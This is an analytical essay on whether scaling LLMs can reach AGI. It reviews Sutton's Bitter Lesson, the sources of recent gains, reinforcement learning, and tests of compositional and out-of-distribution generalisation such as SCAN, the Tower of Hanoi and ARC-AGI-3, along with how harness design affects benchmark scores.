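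This pattern is a serious problem for anyone who designs an AI around a theory of the mind. Sutton warns that "building in how we think we think does not work in the long run." OpenCog's designers decided which kinds of memory and reasoning a mind needs and how they should interact, which is the sort of choice he warns against.

He does not say in the essay that today's method is sufficient, though. He says that search and learning are the two methods that can scale without limit, and OpenCog uses both. His examples needed suitable algorithms as well as faster computers. Even the vision networks he praises build in convolution, which looks for the same pattern at every position in an image. *The Bitter Lesson* gives good reason to prefer algorithms that improve with more computation, but such an algorithm can improve for a long time and still need replacing.

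Sutton himself doubts that LLMs are the right algorithm. In Patel's *Richard Sutton*, an interview from September 2025, he called it "an interesting question" whether they are a case of his bitter lesson. They use enormous amounts of computation, but they also build in human knowledge, and the Internet contains a limited amount of it. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake LLMs, which would be another instance of the bitter lesson. The phrase "dead end" in the interview's publicity is the host's summary of Sutton's view.

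Sutton argues that an LLM predicts what a person would say, whereas an intelligent agent needs to predict what will happen when it acts. An agent can check its prediction against what happens and correct itself. In ordinary use, an LLM gets no comparable feedback and its parameters do not change. He also said that LLMs have no real goal, because predicting a token does not affect the world.

Dwarkesh Patel, the interviewer, replied that imitation could be a starting point. A model that has learned from people gets some answers right, and RL can then improve it from experience. He pointed out that a model had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, so it seemed to have the goal of solving mathematical problems. Sutton accepted that a system can have the goal of finding a proof, but said that mathematics is closer to computation than to learning how the physical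 world behaves. He also conceded that starting from human knowledge need not be harmful in principle, but said it had always turned out badly in practice, perhaps because researchers become attached to that approach.

Patel has the stronger argument about goals, because RL does supply a goal, as Sutton accepts for mathematics. Sutton's point about experience is harder to answer. A computer can check millions of attempted proofs, but nobody can test millions of business plans or medical treatments that way.

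Since then, Sutton has co-founded Oak Lab with his former student Khurram Javed to build agents that learn continuously. According to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton thinks LLMs represent roughly a quarter of intelligence, and the company aims to build a trillion-parameter mind that runs on 20 watts. This plan supports Goertzel's claim that AGI needs new algorithms, but not his case for an explicit store of knowledge.

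### Where recent gains came from

Epoch AI tracks overall progress with its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Epoch estimates each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty together, so it can compare models tested on different benchmarks. The units are arbitrary, so only differences between scores are meaningful. GPT-4 scored about 126, GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026. Epoch found that the best score rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before.

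This is good evidence that progress has not stalled, but it does not identify the cause. The faster trend roughly coincides with the arrival of reasoning models, though OpenAI released the first of these, o1-preview, only in September 2024. The index is also limited by its benchmarks. If they mostly contain familiar kinds of task, closed-scope systems can keep scoring higher. Results on unfamiliar puzzles and unsolved mathematics are more relevant to Goertzel's claim.

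GPT-5 was more capable than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released about five months earlier, but Epoch estimated in 2025 that GPT-5 probably took less compute to train. OpenAI has not published the figures. Epoch's explanation was that OpenAI had put more effort into the training that follows pretraining, where extra compute was then producing larger gains. Epoch expected training compute to rise again with the next generation. If Epoch is right, the advance did not come from a larger pretraining run, but OpenAI may simply have found a better use for additional compute.

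Developers also get more out of each unit of compute as their methods improve. Estimates put this gain in algorithmic efficiency at roughly three to six times a year, with wide uncertainty. After three years, developers could match a given model with 1/27 of the original compute at the low end of that range, or 1/216 at the high end.

Algorithmic progress includes changes that involve no new ideas about how to learn, such as adopting the Chinchilla rule. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) compares this rule with the scaling law that Kaplan and colleagues published in 2020, which recommended larger models and less data. GPT-3 and Google's PaLM had used only about 1.7 and 1.4 tokens per parameter. Switching to the Chinchilla proportions had the same effect as multiplying compute by 1.75 for a model the size of GPT-2 and by four for one the size of PaLM. The switch changed only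 the ratio of data to parameters, not the network's design or its training algorithm, so an efficiency gain of this kind is not evidence that AGI needs new algorithms in Goertzel's sense.

The contributions of compute and efficiency are also hard to separate. If a developer uses four times the compute and makes training three times as efficient, the effect is the same as using twelve times the compute. Removing either improvement would eliminate most of the gain. Some efficiency gains also depend on scale. The Chinchilla rule, for example, is more valuable for larger models. Any estimate of scale's share of recent progress, such as 60%, therefore depends heavily on the method used to divide the credit.

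### Whether reinforcement learning counts as a new algorithm

The largest change to the method since GPT-4 has been the growth of RL on problems with checkable answers. Transformer credits it with much of the recent progress in reasoning, coding and computer use, but notes that most of what models know still comes from pretraining.

In a simple version of the procedure, the model makes ten attempts at a proof and a checker accepts three. Each correct attempt gets a reward of 1 and each faulty one gets 0, so the average is 0.3. The training program subtracts this average from each reward, which gives each correct attempt a weight of 0.7 and each faulty one a weight of −0.3. It uses these weights to make the correct attempts more probable and the faulty ones less probable. The target is now a correct result, so the tokens that reach it need not match anything a person wrote.

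If all ten attempts fail, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing. Pretraining still matters so much because it has to make success likely enough that RL has some successes to reward. For the same reason, RL alone has trouble getting started on problems far beyond the model's present ability, unless developers add easier problems or rewards for partial progress.

Inference compute improves performance by letting the model work for longer, without changing its parameters. In a simplified case, if a model solves a problem in 5% of independent attempts, giving it fifty attempts and a reliable checker to pick out a correct one raises its chance of success to 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92%. Reasoning models can also detect an error and change their approach. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes a growing role for learning while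 the model is in use, after a long period in which the field concentrated on learning during training.

This combination is arguably a new algorithm, because it changes the objective from predicting text to achieving results and creates experience that the pretraining data did not contain. The GPT-5 comparison suggests that it achieved something a larger pretraining run did not. Anyone who predicted in 2023 that more pretraining alone would be enough cannot count reasoning models as a success for that prediction.

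But researchers developed the main ideas of RL decades ago, and in LLMs it still adjusts a transformer by backpropagation. Developers improve results by adding more problems, more attempts and longer reasoning, which is scaling in a broader sense than the original. *The Bitter Lesson* names search and learning as the methods worth scaling, and reasoning models use more of both.

Goertzel's claim requires only algorithms that are new to LLM development, so RL counted as new when developers added it, even though it was decades old. Adding it supports his claim that progress needs more than bigger versions of the same system. But it also weakens his claim that LLM-led systems will fall short, because developers made a substantial addition while keeping the LLM at the centre.

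In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel says the laboratories are trying to scale RL by training models on millions of checkable tasks in thousands of environments, in the hope that this will produce general problem-solving skill. Supporters accept that models need about a million times as much experience in training as people do. They reply that a developer trains a model once for billions of uses, and that what matters afterwards is how quickly the model can learn a new task within a session.

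Patel suspects that a task has to be "grindable" as well as checkable, meaning that a thousand copies of the model can practise it in identical simulations. Programming suits this well because developers can easily copy a software project. Ordering goods from a website is also easy to check, but Amazon would block a thousand agents rehearsing its checkout, and building a realistic copy of each site takes a lot of labour. He thinks this helps to explain why computer use has improved more slowly than coding. If he is right, progress through RL will depend on how much of the world developers can simulate, a practical limit that better simulation tools could ease.

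### What researchers think

The most frequently cited survey of expert opinion on scaling comes from a March 2025 report by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). Of 475 respondents, most of them academics, 76% said that "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI.

This shows that Goertzel's scepticism was a common view. But the respondents were volunteers rather than a random sample of the field, and they answered before GPT-5 and the later reasoning models existed. "Current AI approaches" could also mean either pretraining alone or everything developers were doing at the time, and the 76% may not have agreed on what was missing.

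Prominent AI researchers are less clearly divided over scaling than headlines suggest. Yann LeCun said in 2025, "We are not going to get to human-level AI just by scaling LLMs." The same year, Ilya Sutskever described 2020 to 2025 as the age of scaling, which he thinks is over. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has since estimated a chance of about 50% that "there's still one or two big ideas left that need to be cracked". He added that existing techniques, with some innovation, might scale all the way to AGI. Marcus lists Hassabis among those no longer on board with scaling, which overstates the doubt Hassabis expressed.

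In January 2025, Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI. About fourteen months later, he bet that "there is another new architecture to find." The two statements don't contradict each other. LeCun's wording ("just") and Hassabis's ("some innovation") also allow for LLMs as part of an eventual AGI. Nobody in this group has endorsed the kind of explicit knowledge store Goertzel considers necessary.

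Investors have begun to fund alternatives. The amounts below are from Transformer's survey of companies that raised money or announced new funding in 2026.

| Company | Leading figure | Approach | Funding |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMI Labs | Yann LeCun | World models that predict the consequences of actions | Over $1 billion |
| World Labs | Fei-Fei Li | World models that generate interactive environments | $1 billion |
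| Ineffable Intelligence | David Silver | RL without imitation of human data | Over $1 billion |
| Odyssey | Oliver Cameron | General-purpose world models | $310 million |
| Unreasonable Labs | Yuan Cao | LLMs combined with symbolic methods | $13.5 million |

Most of the money has gone to neural networks with a different training signal. LeCun's design, for instance, compresses an observation into an abstract summary and predicts the next summary, so it doesn't have to predict every pixel or word. The company closest to Goertzel's position has raised little more than 1% of what AMI Labs has. Investors' choices don't establish which approach will work, and even the larger ventures are at an early stage. Cameron compared current general-purpose world models to GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019.

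### How much a new paradigm would change

In Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Scott Alexander argues that needing a new paradigm doesn't mean AGI is far away. He treats the transformer (2017) as the last advance of its size, and modern deep learning, which he dates to 2010, as the last larger one. He then applies Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something that has lasted t years will probably last about t more.

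His figures follow from assuming that the present is equally likely to be at any point in the interval between two advances. If the last advance was t years ago, the chance that the next one arrives within s years is then s/(t + s). For the transformer, t is 9, which gives a 50% chance within nine years and a 25% chance within three. For deep learning, t is 16, which gives a 25% chance within a little over five. Alexander concludes that even someone who thinks AGI needs another advance of this size should see a substantial chance of it arriving in the next three to five years.

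The same formula also gives a 25% chance that the next transformer-sized advance will take more than 27 years. Alexander mentions that the wait could be long but bases his conclusion on the shorter waits. The formula uses almost no information about AI, and its answer changes with the choice of milestones. It also estimates when one more advance will arrive, whereas AGI might need several. His argument shows that AGI isn't necessarily far away just because it needs a new paradigm, but it doesn't support a confident forecast.

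Some people who want a new paradigm already agree with him about timing. In an interview that IBM published in Japanese as *AIに学習を教えた男によれば、人間レベルの知能は思っているよりも近い*, Sutton said that AI still needed breakthroughs, but he put the chance of human-level AI at 25% within five years and 50% within fifteen. Goertzel puts it earlier, at around 2029.

Alexander also expects a new paradigm to continue from the point where LLMs stop, and at about the same rate, because the laboratories could immediately run it on the computers they already have. This prediction is less secure. The discussion of *foom and doom 1 brain in a box in a basement*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, considers an approach that does not learn by imitating people. Such a system might be of little use until shortly before it became superintelligent, so its progress would look nothing like a continuation of the LLM trend. A commenter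 replied that developers could probably combine almost any new approach with imitation, or with LLMs themselves, which would make the transition more gradual. Hyperon would be combined with LLMs in this way, since Goertzel intends to use them as a source of knowledge from the beginning.

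## Controlled experiments on generalising beyond the training data

Researchers can test Goertzel's claim by training a network on data they have chosen and then giving it problems from outside that data. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus makes much the same claim in *Breaking news*, and says he has done so since 1998. He argues that networks generalise within the space of their training examples but have considerable trouble beyond it.

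Such tests are hard to run on a commercial LLM because outsiders rarely know what it was trained on. A problem that looks new may have been in the training data, as with Potapov's spaceship. Many researchers therefore invent a small artificial task and train a network on it from scratch. This lets them know exactly what the training data contains, but the network is usually far smaller than an LLM and trained on much less varied data. If it fails, the cause may be its narrow training rather than a limit shared by all neural networks.

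Tests also differ in what is new about the problems. Suppose a network has learned to turn commands such as "walk twice" into actions.

| What is new | What the network has to do |
|---|---|
| The example | Carry out "run and look twice" after training on many similar commands |
| The combination | Carry out "jump twice" after seeing "jump" only by itself and "twice" only with other verbs |
| The length | Produce 30 actions after training on sequences of 22 or fewer |
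| The rule | Follow the word "backwards", which it has never met, from an explanation or a few examples |

Most machine learning tests use new examples. Goertzel's claim is mainly about the other three kinds of novelty, and new rules come closest to what he means by a "qualitatively very different" context. A new rule is a fair test only if the network receives some information about it, since a person couldn't follow an unexplained rule either.

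### The SCAN experiments

In 1988 the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn argued that neural networks are not plausible models of the mind because they cannot capture systematic compositionality, the ability to understand new combinations of familiar parts. For example, someone who learns the verb "to dax" immediately understands "dax twice".

Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, turned this argument into a test called SCAN. SCAN has 20,910 commands made from 13 words, and the network must translate each into a sequence of actions. For example, "jump opposite left and walk thrice" becomes LTURN LTURN JUMP WALK WALK WALK, because "opposite left" means turning left twice before acting.

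When Lake and Baroni trained networks on a random 80% of the commands, the best one got 99.8% of the rest right. With only 4% of the commands in training, accuracy was about 93%. But when the training sequences had at most 22 actions and the test sequences had 24 to 48, the best network got only 20.8% right. The worst result came when the training data included every kind of command for the other verbs but "jump" only by itself. The network then failed on 98.8% of commands that combined "jump" with other words.

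The network was much more accurate on the same test with "turn left", at 90.3%. The action LTURN also occurs in commands such as "walk left", so the network had been trained on longer sequences containing it. The network needed this sort of evidence for each new word. After Lake and Baroni added eight combined "jump" commands to the training data, accuracy on the remaining ones was 38.3%, and with 32 it was 88.4%. Even the successful networks made strange mistakes. One could carry out "jump right and turn left twice" but not "jump right and turn left".

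Lake and Baroni concluded that the networks could not extract rules with variables, such as "to do *x* twice, do *x* and then do *x* again", where *x* can be any command. A symbolic program applies such a rule to a new verb without further training. Their finding is the best early evidence for adding symbols, but they also suggested another remedy, training a network on many tasks with similar rules until it learned to look for them.

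*Jump to better conclusions* (2018), a direct reply, disputed what SCAN measures, arguing that it does not necessarily test strong generalisation. Lake and Baroni themselves noted that the network had little evidence that jumping was the same sort of action as walking. The networks were small recurrent ones, an older design than the transformer, and were trained only on SCAN. An LLM's training data includes "jump" in a great many sentences, so the 98.8% failure rate cannot be assumed to apply to it. The experiments still show that near-perfect accuracy on new examples does not imply any ability to handle new combinations.

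### Training a network to combine

Six years later, Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, tried their own suggestion. They divided training into many short episodes, each with a few demonstrations followed by a new command. *Overcoming classic challenges for artificial neural networks by providing incentives and practice* (2024) explains that the crucial step is to change the meanings of the basic words at random from one episode to the next. If "dax" means "jump" in one episode and "walk" in another, memorising a meaning doesn't help, so the network has to work out the meanings from the demonstrations and combine them correctly.

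The network, a standard transformer, reached high accuracy on SCAN and on COGS, a test of translating sentences into logical form. It performed about as well as people at learning instructions in an invented language. According to a university announcement by James Devitt, it also did better than GPT-4 at the time.

This is strong evidence that a network can combine familiar parts systematically without built-in symbols, but weaker evidence about general intelligence, because Lake and Baroni designed the training to produce this particular skill. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* (2026) objects that the skill may be limited to the specific task used in training, whereas people behave systematically in entirely new tasks. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* (2025) adds that Fodor and Pylyshyn never denied that a network could implement such abilities, but doubted that learning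 would reliably produce them, and the 2023 network still fails on several examples. *Compositional-ARC* (2025) extends the method beyond language to abstract spatial puzzles, but this does not answer the objection about new tasks, because the network has to be trained on this kind of puzzle too.

More varied data can also help without this special procedure. In *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally* (2026), a transformer's accuracy on new sentence structures in COGS rose from about 2% to above 90% when the training data contained more varied structures of related types. Narrow data may therefore have caused much of the early failure, which would support the view that larger and more diverse training sets help. Goertzel could reply that a person who has learned "dax" can use it without first seeing dozens of related constructions.

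### Written reasoning on unfamiliar combinations

The early SCAN networks produced an answer directly from the command. Reasoning models first write out intermediate steps, known as chain-of-thought reasoning, which should make a new combination easier because the model can work on one part at a time.

Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, used two operations on strings of letters to test whether a network generalises beyond its training data. One moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet, so APPLE becomes NCCYR. The other moves the first letter to the end, so APPLE becomes PPLEA. Each problem applies two operations in a row, and the network has to write the intermediate result before the answer.

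The network was right every time on pairs of operations it had practised. When Zhao and colleagues trained it on three of the four possible pairs and tested it on the fourth, it produced a fully correct solution 0.01% of the time. It got the intermediate step right and then gave the wrong answer, apparently because it continued as it would have for the most similar pair in its training. In one version, the missing pair was moving each letter 13 places, twice. Moving a letter 26 places returns it to its starting point, so the correct answer was the original string, but the network still scored 0.01%.

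Another test reversed the order of the two operations. The network still applied them in the order used in training, so it got every intermediate step wrong, but every final answer was right because the order doesn't affect the result. Its written reasoning was a poor guide to whether it could follow the instructions. After training on four-letter strings, the network also failed on strings of three or five letters, and tended to add or drop letters to make four.

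Zhao and colleagues trained networks with between 62,000 and 3 billion parameters from scratch, and size made little difference. They found similar trends when they fine-tuned two released models, LLaMA3-8B and Qwen3-14B, on the same artificial data. They concluded that chain-of-thought reasoning is "a brittle mirage" outside the training distribution.

The result on new combinations is striking, but the conclusion is too broad. Training on only two operations does little to teach a network that they are separable parts, and the work on varied data suggests that more operations might have changed the result. Zhao and colleagues also report 0% on operations that were absent from training. This is not evidence about reasoning, because a network trained from scratch on these strings had no way to find out what the new operation did. The failures were also easy to repair, since the network quickly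 learned to handle a new kind of problem once it made up about 15 in every 100,000 fine-tuning examples.

Their theorem does not close the gap. It states that, with high probability,

test error ≤ training error + 2BΔ + a term that shrinks with more data

where B is the largest possible error and Δ measures how far the test data differ from the training data, from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for no overlap. If the test uses only new combinations, Δ is 1 and the bound is at least 2B, which is twice the largest possible error. The theorem then allows any result, including a perfect score. The case against chain-of-thought reasoning has to rest on the experiments, and these leave open how a model with far more varied practice would do.

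### Predicting orbits without Newton's laws

A network can also make excellent predictions without learning the principle behind them. Johannes Kepler described the shapes of planetary orbits well enough to predict them, and Isaac Newton later explained them with more general laws. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a transformer trained to predict orbits would learn Newton's laws.

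They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated sequences (20 billion tokens) of the positions of planets and their suns. Its predictions for new solar systems were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 would mean no error. They then fine-tuned the model to predict the gravitational force on each planet. If it had learned Newtonian mechanics, a few examples should have been enough, because the force follows a simple formula, F ∝ m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them.

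The force predictions were poor. Vafa and colleagues used symbolic regression, a search for the formula that best fits a set of numbers, to find the law the predictions implied. They got a different law for each of five samples of solar systems. In one sample, the implied law made force proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), with no dependence on distance. A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities led to the correct law every time.

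That comparison somewhat favours the alternative. A planet much lighter than its sun follows nearly the same orbit whatever its mass, but the force on it is proportional to its mass. The transformer was given only positions, so it had little evidence of a planet's mass, while the comparison model was given the mass. This could explain some of the error, but not why the implied laws varied so much or why some did not depend on distance.

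Tests on the board game Othello suggest a reason for the failure. Networks trained on lists of moves nearly always predicted legal moves. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned a network to reconstruct the board, it often got the board wrong in ways that left the set of legal moves unchanged. It had learned as much about the board as it needed to predict moves. This qualifies the Othello-GPT result, because a network that represents the board internally won't necessarily rely on that representation in a new task.

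The experiments don't show that LLMs cannot do physics, because the networks were small and trained on one subject each, whereas an LLM's training data includes textbooks that state Newton's laws. But they show that accurate prediction is weak evidence of an underlying model, which matters most in fields where no textbook yet exists. They also suggest that a network's design matters. In a simpler task of tracking a walker's position along a line, the transformer did consistently worse than recurrent and related networks. Vafa and colleagues also note that other researchers had recovered Newton's law of gravitation from orbits using a network with his laws of motion built in. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), a follow-up, also looks for an explanation in built-in biases. This evidence favours new network designs, but an explicit store of knowledge is only one way to provide such a bias.

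### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) tested reasoning models that companies had already released, including o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Nobody outside the companies knew exactly what the models had trained on, so the researchers instead controlled the difficulty of the problems, using four puzzles that they could make larger without changing the rules.

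In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so five disks take at least 31 moves and eight take at least 255. The other puzzles involve swapping rows of checkers, ferrying people across a river and rearranging blocks.

Ordinary LLMs did as well as reasoning models or better on easy puzzles. Reasoning models did better on puzzles of medium difficulty, and the accuracy of both kinds fell to near zero on hard ones. As the puzzles neared the difficulty at which reasoning models failed, the models began to write less reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left. Shojaee and colleagues tried giving them the algorithm in the prompt on two puzzles, and it didn't help.

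In his reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, which he says the AI model Claude Opus mostly wrote, Lawsen (2025) argued that the experiments were flawed. River Crossing has no solution with six or more pairs of people and a boat that holds three, yet models got zero for failing to solve it. He also calculated that a Tower of Hanoi solution takes about ten tokens per move, so a limit of 64,000 tokens allows only about 12 disks. When he asked several models for a program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks, they nearly always succeeded in under 5,000 tokens, though he ran few trials.

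Shojaee and colleagues have since dropped the impossible cases and all Hanoi puzzles above 12 disks, but the rest of their result still holds. Lawsen concedes that most models collapsed before nine disks, well within the limit, and suggests that they ended their answers early. But with eight disks, the first wrong move typically came around move 40, and stopping early doesn't explain a wrong move. The models also did badly on River Crossing with three pairs, which can be solved in only 11 moves. Writing a Hanoi program is weaker evidence of reasoning than it seems, because the program is a standard textbook exercise.

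*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) offers a different explanation. Its researchers shuffled the disks' labels so that models could not recite a memorised solution, and found the same collapse. The pattern fitted an accumulation of small random errors, which they distinguish from a failure of reasoning. A fixed chance of error on every move, the simplest version of this idea, does not fully explain the Apple results. A model that solved 95% of five-disk puzzles, which take 31 moves, would then solve about 66% of eight-disk puzzles, which take 255 (0.95^(255/31) ≈ 0.66). Errors must therefore become more frequent as the puzzle grows. Whether or not this counts as a failure of reasoning, it is a real weakness in carrying out long procedures unaided, though a model with a code interpreter can avoid it by running a program.

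Later tests on newer models give mixed results. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) tests models including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview on nine kinds of puzzle, and again reports limits tied to complexity. *Lattice Deduction Transformers* (2026) shows how quickly such limits can change. In April 2026, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V4-Pro solved none of the 200 puzzles they attempted on each benchmark. In October, Claude Opus 5.5 attempted 50 puzzles from each of three sets, and solved 54% of the very hard Sudokus, 26% of the hard mazes and all of the hard Snowflake puzzles. It ran out of tokens on 14 of the Sudokus, so the token limit may explain some of its failures.

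This is a good reason not to treat a score of zero as permanent. But outsiders don't know whether the newer models were trained on similar puzzles, so the scores may have improved because the training now covers more, not because the models generalise further beyond it.

### Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities

If developers extend a model's abilities mainly through RL, it matters whether RL creates new abilities or makes existing ones more reliable. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared LLMs trained by RL on checkable problems with their base models.

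The comparison depends on letting each model try a problem many times. Suppose a base model solves one problem in 2% of attempts and another in 1%. RL might raise the first rate to 60% and lower the second to zero. The trained model would do much better on a single attempt, but with several hundred attempts the base model would probably solve both problems and the trained model only one.

Yue and colleagues found this kind of narrowing. As RL continued, the range of problems a model could solve at all often shrank, and the base model already sometimes produced the reasoning that the trained model used. Six popular RL methods gave similar results. Distillation, in which a model trains on the output of a stronger one, could add new reasoning patterns.

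These were real LLMs, so the result applies more directly to current products than the experiments with letters or orbits. It also fits the fact that RL needs some successes to reward. But "already in the base model" can be misleading, because an LLM gives some probability to almost any sequence of tokens. If a correct proof would turn up once in a trillion attempts, it makes little practical sense to say the model could already find it.

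RL can also reach such rare successes in stages. Suppose a proof needs three unfamiliar steps and the model tries each with a probability of 1%. It will produce all three about once in a million attempts, too rarely for RL to reinforce. If training on easier problems first raises each probability to 50%, the full proof will appear in about one attempt in eight. Curriculum training is based on this idea. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) claims that such training takes models beyond what the base model could do.

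Shojaee and colleagues found that reasoning models and ordinary LLMs did about equally well on a standard set of mathematics problems when they had the same number of tokens for repeated attempts. On puzzles of medium difficulty, the reasoning models kept a clear advantage. The findings of Yue and colleagues are therefore better read as showing a limit of the RL methods they tested than a limit of RL in general. Yue and colleagues themselves say that current methods have not realised RL's potential.

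### Symbols that networks form by themselves

All these tests use a network's answers to infer what it has learned. In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) instead looked inside Llama3-70B, a released LLM with 70 billion parameters, while it worked out abstract rules from examples. They found that it did this in three stages, each carried out by a different set of attention units, or "heads".

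For example, suppose the model has to continue the text "cat dog cat, red blue red, sun moon". Symbol abstraction heads, in the early layers, convert the words into variables according to how they relate to each other, so that "sun" becomes the first item and "moon" the second. Symbolic induction heads, in the middle layers, find the pattern in these variables and predict that the first item comes next. Retrieval heads, in the later layers, look up the word that the variable stands for and produce "sun".

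This is close to the ability that Lake and Baroni found missing in 2017, which is to apply a rule to any *x*. It developed in Llama during ordinary training without anyone designing it in, which undermines any argument that neural networks cannot work with variables unless developers add symbols. Yang and colleagues say it points towards a resolution of the old dispute between symbolic and neural approaches, because the network's abstract reasoning seems to depend on symbols of a kind. The study covers only one model and one family of tasks, so it doesn't establish how much of an LLM's reasoning works this way.

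*What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) describes how these mechanisms arise in networks trained from scratch on a similar task. When the training data had little variety, with small vocabularies and few rules, networks first solved the task with simple statistics and developed symbolic mechanisms only after much longer training. This result did not depend on a helpful bias built into the architecture. It suggests why networks that practised two operations on strings of letters might fail at a new combination while a broadly trained LLM succeeds.

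Goertzel's claim that AGI needs explicit symbols is the one these mechanisms weaken most, at least where the reason given is that networks cannot form abstractions. They do not affect another part of his argument for a shared store, which is that the system should be able to keep its abstractions, examine them and rewrite them. The variables in Llama3-70B are temporary patterns of activity that help to predict the next token, and Yang and colleagues did not test whether an LLM can keep, examine and rewrite its abstractions.

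## Results on new puzzles and unsolved problems

Experiments on small networks do not settle how the largest commercial models handle new tasks. Secret puzzles test this better because developers cannot train models on puzzles they have never seen. Unsolved mathematical problems have the further advantage that no solution existed for a model to copy.

### How ARC-AGI tests new skills

The AI researcher François Chollet published the first ARC-AGI benchmark, ARC-AGI-1, in 2019 and argued that intelligence is how efficiently a system acquires new skills, not how well it performs any particular task. Each ARC-AGI-1 task shows a few pairs of coloured grids in which the same rule turns the first grid into the second. The system has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. In a simple task, every pair might show a closed outline and then the same outline filled with red. The rules rely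 only on basic ideas such as objects, symmetry and inside versus outside. Every task has its own rule, and official scores come from private tasks. ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, kept this format but made the rules more complex, so people need about 300 seconds per task instead of 30.

ARC-AGI-3 replaced the grid puzzles with 135 small games in March 2026. The ARC Prize Foundation, which developed the games, explains in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that the player sees a 64-by-64 grid in 16 colours and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody tells the player what the controls do or how to win. Later levels combine ideas from earlier ones. The designers left out words, numbers and familiar symbols, and tried to make every game different from the others. They considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was less than half as long as two separate solutions combined.

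One game, tu93, is a maze with guards and moving patrols. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how Astra approached the game when Astra could write and run code. Astra first wrote a program to find routes through the maze. It then added combat rules and a model of how the patrols moved, and wrote another program to compare its predictions with what happened on the screen.

The score depends on how many actions the system takes. If a good human tester needed 10 actions to finish a level, a system that needs 20 gets (10/20)², or 25%, and one that needs 100 gets 1%. Later levels count for more, so in a five-level game, a system that finishes only the first three can score at most (1 + 2 + 3)/15, or 40%. The testers stop a system once it has used five times the human number of actions on a level, so even one that finished every level at the slowest permitted pace would score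 about 4%. A score below 1% therefore means the system did not finish most levels.

When ARC Prize says humans can solve 100% of the games, it means that at least two of the ten members of the public who tried each game finished it. The designers kept only games that met this standard. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the game logs that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

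### The scores so far

| Benchmark | Date | System | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2020 | Competition winner, searching through combinations of hand-written operations | About 20% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2024 | Competition entry, a neural network that trains further on each task's examples | 53.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 2025 | Competition winner, a 4-billion-parameter network from Nvidia | 24% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% |
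| ARC-AGI-3 | July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol, standard harness | 7.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, standard harness | 62.7% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, harness that keeps its reasoning state | 99.9% |

The competitions strictly limited computation, so the entries from 2024 and 2025 don't show what the largest commercial models could do at the time. But the first LLM scores on ARC-AGI-3 were low even compared with those of much simpler programs. A small network trained by RL had scored 12.58% on a preview of the benchmark, according to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), although the preview used fewer games.

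*ARC-AGI-3* reports that in March 2026, after years of larger pretraining runs, LLMs without extended reasoning still performed poorly on even the first version of the ARC-AGI benchmark. Performance improved with OpenAI's o1 and o3, which reason at length before answering. This is further evidence that pretraining alone was not enough.

### Memory and the two harnesses

With the standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. After GPT-5.6 Sol scored badly, OpenAI found that the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. Sol therefore had to work out the game again at each turn. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction, which summarises old messages instead of deleting them, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth as many output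 tokens.

ARC Prize's Provider Adapter, the harness in which Astra scored 99.9%, has the same two features. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 96.7% in this harness even with its reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points more than in the standard harness at maximum effort. The article also corrects a widely repeated comparison between Astra's 99.9% and Sol's 7.8%, since the two scores came from different harnesses.

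The most likely explanation is that Astra could already work out unfamiliar rules, but the standard harness kept making it lose what it had worked out. The result for "none" is puzzling because if the model did no private reasoning in that setting, it had no reasoning to lose. The gain there must then have come mainly from something else, perhaps compaction. The cause is hard to determine because ARC Prize cannot see the state that OpenAI's system preserves.

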